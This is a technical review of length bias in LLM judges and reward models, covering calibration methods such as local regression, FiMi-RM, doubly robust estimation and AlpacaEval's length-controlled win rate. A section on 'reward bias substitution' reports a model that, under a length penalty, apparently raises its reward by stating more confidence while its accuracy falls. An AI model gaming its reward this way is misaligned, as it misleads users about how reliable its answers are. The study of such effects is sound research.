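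Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build on the second picture. They split the quality a judge perceives in a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response, which they assume depends on properties like correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the instruction, which they measure with a conditional entropy. They assume quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

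In a test of the split, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval under different prompts and judged each answer against its own ordinary answer. Pasting the ordinary answer three times triples the length but adds no information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. So did answers padded with trivia and tangents. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, the win rate was 16.0% for concise answers and 65.8% for detailed ones. Ten widely used reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest.

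The result for pasted answers depends on the judge. Llama3-70B behaved like GPT-4, but the smaller Llama3-8B gave pasted answers a significantly higher win rate. A weak judge may reward repetition that a stronger one penalises.

Hu and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write answers in each of five length ranges. They use these answers as length-matched references in a benchmark called AdapAlpaca. Comparing them with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words, also gives a rough dose-response curve.

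| Range requested (words) | Average length | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

From each length range to the next, 100 more words add about 13 percentage points, then 8, then 5, and finally subtract 2. Extrapolating from the shortest answers would therefore badly overestimate the gain for the longest. Every row uses the same instructions and the same writer, so differences between prompts or models cannot explain the curve. It measures the effect of asking GPT-4 for a given length, including everything GPT-4 adds or drops to reach it.

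In the last row, information mass still rises while the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, such as less consistency. That may be right, but they do not measure desirability separately, so their evidence that it fell is the same drop in win rate they are trying to explain. The experiments show that a judge responds to both the quality and the amount of material, but they do not show that the two effects add, which is hard to test without a separate measure of desirability.

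Their human ratings are better evidence of whether the judge is making a mistake. Twenty-five people who work with language models compared the same kinds of answers, and concise answers won 10.8% of the time while detailed ones won 61.6%. Going from concise to detailed therefore raised the win rate by 51 percentage points with people and 50 with GPT-4, so in this comparison the judge rewards length about as much as people do. People could share the bias, and the comparison can't rule that out because it changes length and information together.

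### Longer versions with the same content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to pull the two apart with rewrites. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of a language model against a reward model.) In their causal graph, a prompt leads to a response through two factors, its content and its length, and the reward model scores the response. The two factors may influence each other, which is why ordinary data cannot separate them. The method rests on three assumptions:

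- Content and length together approximately describe a response, and affect the reward only through it.
- A rewriter can change one of them and preserve the other.
- When two responses are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content.

Kim and colleagues sort responses by length into five bins, with boundaries at quantiles of the data, and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. GPT-4o-mini then writes two kinds of variant. A content-fixed rewrite matches one response's length to that of the response it is compared with by adding or deleting filler and redundant sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. A length-fixed rewrite keeps the length but removes details or substitutes other information. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

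The content-fixed rewrites can be used to test a pair of responses for length bias. Suppose the reward model scores response A above the shorter response B. The preference flips if B scores higher once A is shortened to B's length, or once B is lengthened to A's. The flip ratio is the share of these comparisons that flip, and a pair counts as biased if its ratio is above 0.5. Using OpenLLaMA-3B to score the responses, Kim and colleagues flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) as biased.

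For this figure, the researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred response was longer and in a different bin, which made length bias unusually likely to appear. The figure therefore does not mean that length decides nearly half of all preferences. Like a win rate, the flip ratio also depends on how far apart the scores were, so two datasets with the same effect of length can have very different flip ratios.

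Some flips may be caused by rewording rather than length. Any rewording shifts a score slightly, which can be enough to reverse the preference when two responses are nearly tied. Rewording the responses at their original length would show how often this happens. Changes of format are a particular concern. *Judging the Judges* found that four of five AI judges preferred answers in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. If reward models also favor Markdown, a rewrite that changes both length and format can flip a preference because of the format.

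Kim and colleagues then retrained reward models on the flagged pairs. They relabelled each flipped comparison to favour the response whose content the flip had indicated was better, and added variants of the same length with degraded content as examples of worse responses. They tested the models on pairs where human voters preferred a response at least two length bins shorter than the other. The original reward model agreed with the voters on 24.9% of these pairs, and the fully retrained versions agreed on 49.3% and 50.8%.

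A reward model that ignored length and guessed would score about 50% on the same test, so these results show that the retrained model no longer strongly prefers long responses, but not that it judges content instead. On RewardBench-1, a general benchmark of paired responses, average accuracy was 48.6% for the original model and 50.6% for the retrained one, both close to guessing. The language models trained against these reward models provide better evidence. With the retrained reward model, responses were 45% shorter on average, yet their win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%.

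*Judging the Judges* used two sets of pairs, one in which the longer answer should not be better and one in which it should. For each of the 50 questions in the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and an expansion meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. For the second set, the study took 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each one at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The expansion score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

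| Judge | Expansion score | Complete answer preferred to truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

If the judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean a 72% to 28% split. The study concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, while GPT-4o and Claude are more sensitive to quality. The truncation results do little to support this, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also choose the complete one every time. The results do rule out a judge that ignores both length and completeness, or one that prefers short answers.

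The expansion scores make up most of the evidence, and they have problems of their own. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original. The study kept these pairs and treated whichever answer was actually longer as the long one, so in almost a third of the comparisons the long answer is the original. The study also describes the added material as mostly filler, but the instruction was to add detail and elaboration, which sounds more like the explanation row of the bread table. A judge that favors explanation would then get a positive score even if length itself had no effect on its ratings.

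With 50 pairs and no ties, chance could move a score near zero by about 0.28 in either direction, so neither GPT-4o nor Claude differs clearly from a neutral judge. Their scores also changed when the prompt required step-by-step analysis, Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Explanation can also lower a score. In their tests on school mathematics, Fein and colleagues asked for rewrites two to three times as long, with more explanation, more detail at each step and more context, but the same final answer. They then measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. From concise to verbose solutions, this share rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for the older DeBERTa model but fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points for the other four. Naming the kind of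 material added is therefore necessary but not enough, since a worked step that helps a beginner may be padding when a reward model already has the right answer in its input.

### When the text determines its own length

Most scores developers already have are for responses that nobody rewrote. To estimate the effect of length from these scores, an analyst has to adjust statistically for content, which requires responses with similar content but different lengths.

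The complete text of a response contains every feature a judge can react to, but it also determines the response's length, so adjusting for it leaves no variation in length to study. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes this problem for attributes that are present or absent, whose probability given the text is 0 or 1. For a continuous treatment such as length, all the probability falls on a single value. A larger dataset would not help, because responses with the same words always have the same word count.

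A summary of the text can fail in the same way. Analysts often represent a text by an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that full embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text had the feature they were studying. An embedding also adds many controls at once, and *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a result by D'Amour and colleagues that strict overlap disappears as the number of controls grows.

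The choice of controls determines which rows of the table count as the effect of length, and stricter controls leave less variation in length to study. If the analyst adjusts for the exact words of the bread answers, each answer has only one possible length. If they adjust for the list of facts, answers with the same four facts might run from 40 to 90 words, and the extra words are filler, repetition and explanation. If they adjust only for the question, lengths might run from 15 to 120 words, but the longer answers also contain more facts.

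Feldman and colleagues look for a compromise by removing information about the treatment from the embedding. They predict each number in the embedding from the treatment and keep only the remainder, which is called residualising. Their theory requires that texts with the same controls still vary in the treatment, and that treated and untreated texts with the same controls differ by at most $\delta$ in their other features. If the average outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of those features, the bias is at most $2L\delta$. Suppose long and short answers still differ by half a fact after adjustment, and each fact changes the score by up to 0.3 points. The bias could then reach 0.3 points, which could account for all of an estimated effect of that size.

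Residualising the controls on length has a serious drawback for ordinary responses. If long answers contain two more facts than short ones on average, subtracting the number of facts predicted from length makes the averages equal, so adjusting for what remains leaves the two-fact difference in the comparison. In a linear regression that codes answers as long or short, the adjusted estimate is identical to the unadjusted one.

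In simulations, residualised controls gave much less bias than full embeddings. But Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcomes from the residualised controls, so the information they had removed could not confound the result. They also put versions of every original text in both groups. This balance, which a set of ordinary long and short responses lacks, removes many differences between the groups before any adjustment.

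*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead uses the internal representations of the language model that generated the texts. Adjusting for a text's whole representation would fail because the representation determines the treatment, so the researchers learn a much smaller summary, called the deconfounder. It must capture what else affects the outcome without being a function of the treatment.

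This works only if the treatment and the confounding features are separable, which *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) states as two requirements. For length, they are that content must not determine how long a response is, and that length must not determine content. The first is plausible, because a writer can usually phrase the same facts more or less briefly. The second is reasonable if length is a nuisance, but hard to defend if length carries information. A model limited to 50 words has to leave facts out, and one that must write 900 will add more. The number of facts is then partly a result of length, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect a developer would see from changing the limit.

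## Estimating the curve from responses already scored

The simplest correction for length ignores content and subtracts a fixed amount per character:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x)=r(x)-\alpha\,|x|,$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward model's score for response $x$ and $|x|$ is its length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use a value of $\alpha$ from earlier work, 0.001, which means that 1,000 extra characters cost one point.

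This length penalty assumes that every character adds the same amount to the score and that the analyst knows the amount in advance. But reward models use different scales, so one point may decide most comparisons for one model and hardly any for another. When Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, the penalty made one reward model's ranking agree less well with outside rankings and had almost no effect on another's. Across 33 reward models, it lowered the average absolute correlation between length and score only from 0.29 to 0.21, partly because it made some models favour short responses.

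A constant penalty per unit of length also fails when the effect of length is nonlinear. If each token adds 0.01 to the score up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 per token is right for responses of up to 100 tokens but subtracts 2 points too many from a 300-token response.

ODIN, a method from 2024, separates length from quality during training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), where $r = r_Q + r_L$. The method uses the Pearson correlation to measure how closely a score follows length, and aims for a correlation of zero between $r_Q$ and length. Developers then use $r_Q$ alone.

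This removes the need to choose a length penalty per character, but a Pearson correlation measures only linear association. If the quality scores are 0, 1 and 0 at 100, 200 and 300 tokens, their correlation with length is zero, even though length determines them completely.

### A separate average at each length

Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length,

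$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|),$$

and that the true reward does not vary with length on average:

$$E\big[r^*(x_1)-r^*(x_2)\,\big|\,|x_1|,|x_2|\big]=0.$$

If so, any difference between the average scores at two lengths must come from the bonus. The estimates also assume that the bonus changes slowly with length and that the data contain enough responses near every length.

Their simplest version averages the scores of all responses within a set distance of a given length. A short distance leaves few responses to average, while a long one blurs the curve. They therefore also use LOWESS, a standard smoothing method that fits a short straight line around each response:

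1. Take the responses closest to it in length, by default a third of the dataset.
2. Give each neighbour the weight $(1-(d/D)^3)^3$, where $d$ is its distance in length and $D$ is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. A neighbour halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of score on length, and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Measure how far each score lies from its fitted value, reduce the weight of the outliers, and fit again. Scores more than six times the median distance away get no weight. Repeat this step three times.
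5. Subtract the final fitted value from the original score.

For 300,000 scores, this takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse response. Local regression combined with the per-character penalty raised the benchmark scores of the 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. Four models did worse, by about one point at most. Local regression alone reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score to 0.02, but this is nearly automatic because the method subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. When they replaced length with the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, the average gain was 1.86 points.

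In theory, the extra penalty should make no difference, because the local lines absorb any constant slope subtracted beforehand. On RewardBench, the remaining correlation with length is almost the same with and without the penalty. On AlpacaEval, however, the two versions give quite different results, and the published algorithm does not account for the difference.

It is also hard to tell from the RewardBench results whether the curve's bends matter. The dataset is small, so Huang and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood from a third of the responses to 90% of them, and a curve fitted that way can bend only gently.

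### A curve learned during training

Zhao and colleagues fit the curve with a small neural network while they train the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with ordinary training on people's preferences, so the reward model picks up whatever length preference the data contain. The small network then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. Its input is a length encoding, which turns the number of tokens $|x|$ into 32 numbers, much as language models encode a word's position. Training maximises $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$, the absolute correlation between the actual scores $r$ and the network's predictions $\hat r=f(|x|)$.

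Finally, the reward model trains to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{preferences}}+|\rho(r,\hat r)|.$$

The first term keeps the reward model accurate in predicting people's choices, and the second makes its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two models, with eight steps for each, so that the curve is updated as the reward model changes.

FiMi-RM also uses a Pearson correlation, but it can detect curved relations because its network transforms length nonlinearly before the correlation is computed. The function of length that correlates most highly with the scores is the average score at each length, so FiMi-RM estimates essentially the same curve as local regression. However, multiplying the predictions by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so the fitted curve shows where the relation bends but not how many points the score changes over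 100 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues found that the curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some cases falls slightly. Very short answers may be incomplete, so the early rise may partly reflect better answers. The bend therefore does not prove that the reward model stops rewarding length itself at 100 tokens.

The corrected reward models were tested on about 5,000 pairs, split by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

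| Reward model | Base model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Uncorrected | Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | Gemma2-9B | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
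| ODIN | Gemma2-9B | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma2-9B | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM nearly closes the accuracy gap between pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one, while leaving overall accuracy about the same. Zhao and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost on pairs with a longer chosen response had come from the shortcut of favoring length. People chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model that always picked the longer one would get those 58% right and the rest wrong.

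But equal accuracy on both kinds of pair may not be the right target. If people often chose the longer response because it was more informative, the difference in quality is probably larger in those pairs, and a reward model that judged only quality would be more accurate on them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not be independent of length.

Their results from further training are more persuasive. They used each reward model to relabel preference data, then trained language models on the new labels. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 174 tokens after training on FiMi-RM's labels and 254 after training on the uncorrected reward model's. The shorter answers still won more often against the starting model, 67.3% of the time compared with 61.7%. GPT-4 was the judge, and any preference it had for long answers would have worked against FiMi-RM.

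### When better responses are also longer

Local regression and FiMi-RM treat the entire relation between length and average score as bias. This is correct only if true quality is the same, on average, at every length. In the human ratings that Hu and colleagues collected, detailed answers won far more often than concise ones, which makes that condition doubtful.

An invented example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose each fact adds 0.5 to a score and every 100 tokens add 0.1, whatever they contain. Responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have one, two and three facts on average, so their average scores are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The fitted curve rises by 0.6 per 100 tokens, but only 0.1 of that is the effect of length.

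Now compare two answers to the same question.

| | Tokens | Facts | Score | Score minus the effect of length | Score minus the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 300 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Answer B has more facts and should win after a correct adjustment. Subtracting the fitted curve also removes the credit for the two extra facts that a 300-token answer usually contains, so answer A wins. A larger dataset or a better smoother would only make the estimate of the wrong curve more precise. If longer responses were worse on average, the curve would be too flat, and some of the length bonus would remain after subtraction.

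RewardBench seems to violate the assumption. Huang and colleagues provide a multiplier that controls how much of the fitted curve to subtract. If the curve measured the length bonus exactly, a multiplier of 1 should work best. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that Huang and colleagues found the best value on RewardBench to be about 1.4. This suggests that the better responses on this benchmark tend to be shorter, and that some of the 3.11-point gain may come from favouring short responses.

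Another problem is that the method fits a single curve to responses to many different prompts. Suppose factual questions get 50-token answers that score 0, and essay questions get 400-token answers that score 2, while small differences in length between answers to the same question have no effect on the score. The curve then rises by 2 points over 350 tokens. Subtracting it would penalise the longer of two answers to the same essay question, even though the reward model gave both the same score.

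*Reward Bias Substitution* shows that something like this happens in practice. The researchers generated 64 responses per prompt with a small Llama model and scored them with five reward models, before and after local-regression calibration. On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the average absolute correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but among responses to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations for AlpacaEval and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

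| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

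After calibration, the four newer models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. Differences between prompts could explain the reversal. Harder mathematics problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, so the curve would fall with length. Subtracting it would then favour the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

When a reward model picks the best of several drafts, it compares only responses to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation matters. After calibration, the share of GSM8K problems for which the selected solution was correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than one percentage point with the other four.

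A simple remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve, though this does not remove differences in quality between responses to the same prompt.

### Adjusting for measured differences

An analyst can adjust for other measured features of the prompts and responses. Suppose half of all prompts are factual questions and half are essay questions, but 80% of the 400-token answers are essays. At that length, essays score 2 on average and factual answers score 0, so the existing 400-token answers average 1.6. If every answer had 400 tokens, only half would be essays, and the average would be 1.0, which is the correct point on the dose-response curve.

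One way to recover it is to weight the answers using the generalized propensity score, $\pi(a\mid x)$, the density of length $a$ among answers with measured features $x$. This requires a correct model of length. In the example, this density is 0.004 per token for essays at 400 tokens and 0.001 for factual answers. The density over all answers is 0.0025. Dividing this overall density by the propensity score gives each essay a weight of 0.625 and each factual answer a weight of 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0 = 1.0. Another way is to fit a model $\mu(x,a)$ that predicts the score from the features and the length, set every length to 400 and average the predictions, which requires the score model to be correct.

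Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, combine the two approaches so that only one of the models has to be correct. Applied to response length, their method would work as follows:

1. Estimate the score model $\mu(x,a)$ and the propensity score $\pi(a\mid x)$, using any suitable regression or machine learning method.
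2. For each response, with length $A$, score $Y$ and features $X$, compute an adjusted score,

$$\xi=\frac{\varpi(A)}{\pi(A\mid X)}\,\big[Y-\mu(X,A)\big]+m(A).$$

3. Fit a smooth curve of $\xi$ on length.

Here $\varpi(A)$ is the overall density of length $A$, and $m(A)$ is the average prediction if every response had that length. The first term corrects this average using the response's own weighted prediction error.

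Suppose the score model predicts 0.5 instead of 0 for 400-token factual answers but is right about essays. The average prediction $m(400)$ is then 1.25. A factual answer that scores 0 gets an adjusted score of 2.5 × (0 − 0.5) + 1.25 = 0. An essay that scores 2 has no prediction error, so its adjusted score is 1.25. Since 80% of the answers at this length are essays, the average is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0, which is the correct value. If the score model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the average.

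In simulations with 1,000 observations and a yes-or-no outcome, Kennedy and colleagues found that prediction alone had an average bias of 2.6 percentage points when the outcome model was wrong. Weighting alone had a bias of 2.4 points when the dose model was wrong. The combined method had a bias of about 0.75 points when either model was wrong and 2.0 points when both were. When the outcome model was right, however, prediction alone was more accurate than the combined method.

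They also used the method to estimate how nurse staffing affects a hospital's risk of being penalized for too many readmissions, with data from 2,976 American hospitals. The estimated risk was about 73% at any staffing level below 5 nurse hours per patient day, then fell to about 60% at 11 hours. A single slope would not have shown that the risk was flat below 5 hours.

The main obstacle for text is choosing the features $X$. They can include the prompt, its type and the model that wrote the response, but not the complete text, because the text determines the length. A rating of the response's quality would help only if it came from a source without a length bias. Even then, adjusting for it could remove part of the effect of a length limit. The double protection covers errors in the two models, but not an important feature missing from both.

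The method also needs good support, meaning that each kind of prompt has responses across the range of lengths being studied. If only one in a thousand answers to yes-or-no questions has 400 tokens, that answer gets an enormous weight, and one unusual score can move the whole curve. Sampling many responses to each prompt from several models would help. Even with good support, a curve takes more data to estimate than a single average. Cutting the error to a quarter typically requires 32 times as many observations for a smooth curve and 16 times as many for an average.

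Kennedy and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can satisfy their assumptions by design. For text, a researcher could draw a target length at random for each prompt and ask a model to meet it. Differences between prompts would then no longer confound the comparison. But the estimate would still include the effect of any change in content, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment with requested lengths.

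### Medical judges and the logarithm of length

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) made many of these comparisons within the same question. They had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. The same eight models then judged the answers, each ranking all eight answers to a question from best to worst without seeing which model wrote which. In a second task, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns.

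The study reports how rank changes when length doubles, which implies a regression on the logarithm of length. A regression of roughly this form would produce such estimates:

$$\text{rank}_{kqj}=-\beta\,\log_2 L_{qj}+u_{kq}+g_j+p_{kqj}+\varepsilon_{kqj}.$$

Here $L_{qj}$ is the length of model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $k$ is the judge. The term $u_{kq}$ limits the comparison to answers that one judge ranked for one question. The terms $g_j$ and $p_{kqj}$ adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. First place has rank 1, so a positive $\beta$ is the number of places gained per doubling of length.

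| Task | Places gained per doubling (95% interval) | Change in rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.43) | +0.59 |
| Consultation, 2 turns | 1.66 (1.39 to 1.93) | +0.68 |
| Consultation, 4 turns | 2.83 (2.53 to 3.13) | +1.15 |
| Consultation, 6 turns | 3.00 (2.69 to 3.30) | +1.23 |
| Consultation, 8 turns | 2.70 (2.36 to 3.04) | +1.15 |

These differences are large in a list of eight. The study's main finding is that judges favour their own model's answers, by an average of 1.22 places on the physicians' questions.

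Because each judge ranks answers to the same question, the pattern cannot come from difficult questions getting both longer answers and harsher judgments. It also cannot come from a model that always writes long, excellent answers, because the regression adjusts for each model's average rank. The regression therefore tests whether a model ranks better on questions where its answer is unusually long compared with the other models' answers.

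This is still only an association, because a model may write more on questions it can answer better. Ansari and colleagues say that added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both could explain the result. Their physician review is incomplete, so they have no independent measure of quality to adjust for.

Ranks also limit what the estimates can predict. If all eight answers doubled in length, they would still occupy places one to eight, so the average rank could not improve. The estimate describes one answer getting longer while the other seven stay the same. It also depends on how much the eight differ in length. If all eight have nearly the same length, a small proportional difference can separate first place from last, and the estimated gain per doubling will be large. This might explain part of the difference between the tasks, but the rubric scores, which judges do not have to spread out,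 show a similar pattern.

A regression on the logarithm of length also cannot show a curve that flattens or turns down, a shape that Zhao and colleagues found for some reward models.

### What happens after the correction

A correction that works on existing responses can still have unwanted effects when developers train a language model with the corrected scores, but some results are encouraging. Huang and colleagues chose preferred responses for training using calibrated scores instead of the original ones, which raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for models based on Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for those based on Gemma2-9B.

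*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a less welcome result with the simple length penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model. For each prompt, the training method sampled four responses and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

$$r(x)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each setting, they ran the training four times from different random seeds, for 600 steps each. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, where each model also had to state how confident it was in its answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, served as a check on general ability.

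| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But with the strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$), the models answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused both. The size of the harm is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29% to 52%. The changes at $\lambda=4$ could be due to chance.

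The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that once a correction reduces the reward for length, the model learns to raise its reward through another feature. They argue that expressions of doubt take up tokens and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty further encourages the model to drop its hedges. This is plausible, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell. It rose from 24 to 43 percentage points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points. The length penalty may simply have made the answers worse. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward depended more on stated confidence after training, and they used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

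The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot, in general, distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts training onto another unwanted feature or lowers true quality. This is so even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome also depends on which responses the language model tends to produce. To tell these cases apart, developers have to train a model with the corrected scores, or at least use them to select responses, and then measure quality and other features as well as length. The researchers surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none had measured the confidence of the resulting responses.

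## The length-controlled win rate

Local regression and FiMi-RM correct a reward model's scores. For an AI judge that only picks a winner, a correction has to adjust the win rate. The best-known correction of this kind is from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what people ask a chatbot. For each instruction, the judge compares the evaluated model's response with a fixed baseline model's. Since January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo has been the default baseline and judge. It receives the two responses in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

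Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's existing verdicts and use it to predict how the judge would have decided, without generating new responses.

### The regression

For evaluated model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right).$$

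The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage or disadvantage. It acts like a difference between two scores in the Bradley–Terry model.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference over all instructions. The tanh function is zero when the lengths are equal, is nearly linear for small differences, and approaches 1 for much longer responses and −1 for much shorter ones. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expect each further increase in length to matter less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets the size of the effect, and each evaluated model has its own.

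The instruction term accounts for differences between tasks. For example, the baseline may be much better at coding than at poetry. $\gamma_x$ is higher for instructions on which the baseline is easier to beat, and the coefficient $\psi_m$ describes how closely the evaluated model follows that pattern. The instruction term mainly reduces noise, but it also helps when an instruction affects both the lengths and the verdict.

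The formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. If a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the prediction is 50%. If the two models swap places, every term changes sign, so a prediction of 40% becomes 60%.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit it to all the models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ set to 1, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. They then keep those difficulties and estimate the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the published results of the old ones. With 128 models, the regression has 1,189 parameters and uses 103,040 verdicts. To limit overfitting, they penalize large coefficients and use five-fold cross-validation.

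To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions over the instructions:

$$100\cdot E_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

The fitted coefficients also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard. If one model's term against the baseline is −0.4 and another's is 0.2, the difference is −0.6. Leaving instructions aside, the first model should beat the second 35.4% of the time at equal length.

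### A worked example

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. A response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.762 = 0.21, or a 55.2% chance of winning. The table gives the predictions at other lengths, and its last column gives the slope of the curve, $\phi\,P(1-P)(1-\tanh^2)$, where $P$ is the predicted win rate.

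| Length difference (standard deviations) | tanh | Predicted win rate | Slope (percentage points per standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.964 | 23.7% | 1.0 |
| −1 | −0.762 | 26.7% | 6.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 40.1% | 19.2 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 55.2% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 59.2% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 59.8% | 0.2 |

The second and third columns give a dose-response curve, with the length difference as the dose. The curve is steepest near equal length and almost flat beyond two standard deviations. The predicted win rate stays below 59.9% no matter how long the responses become.

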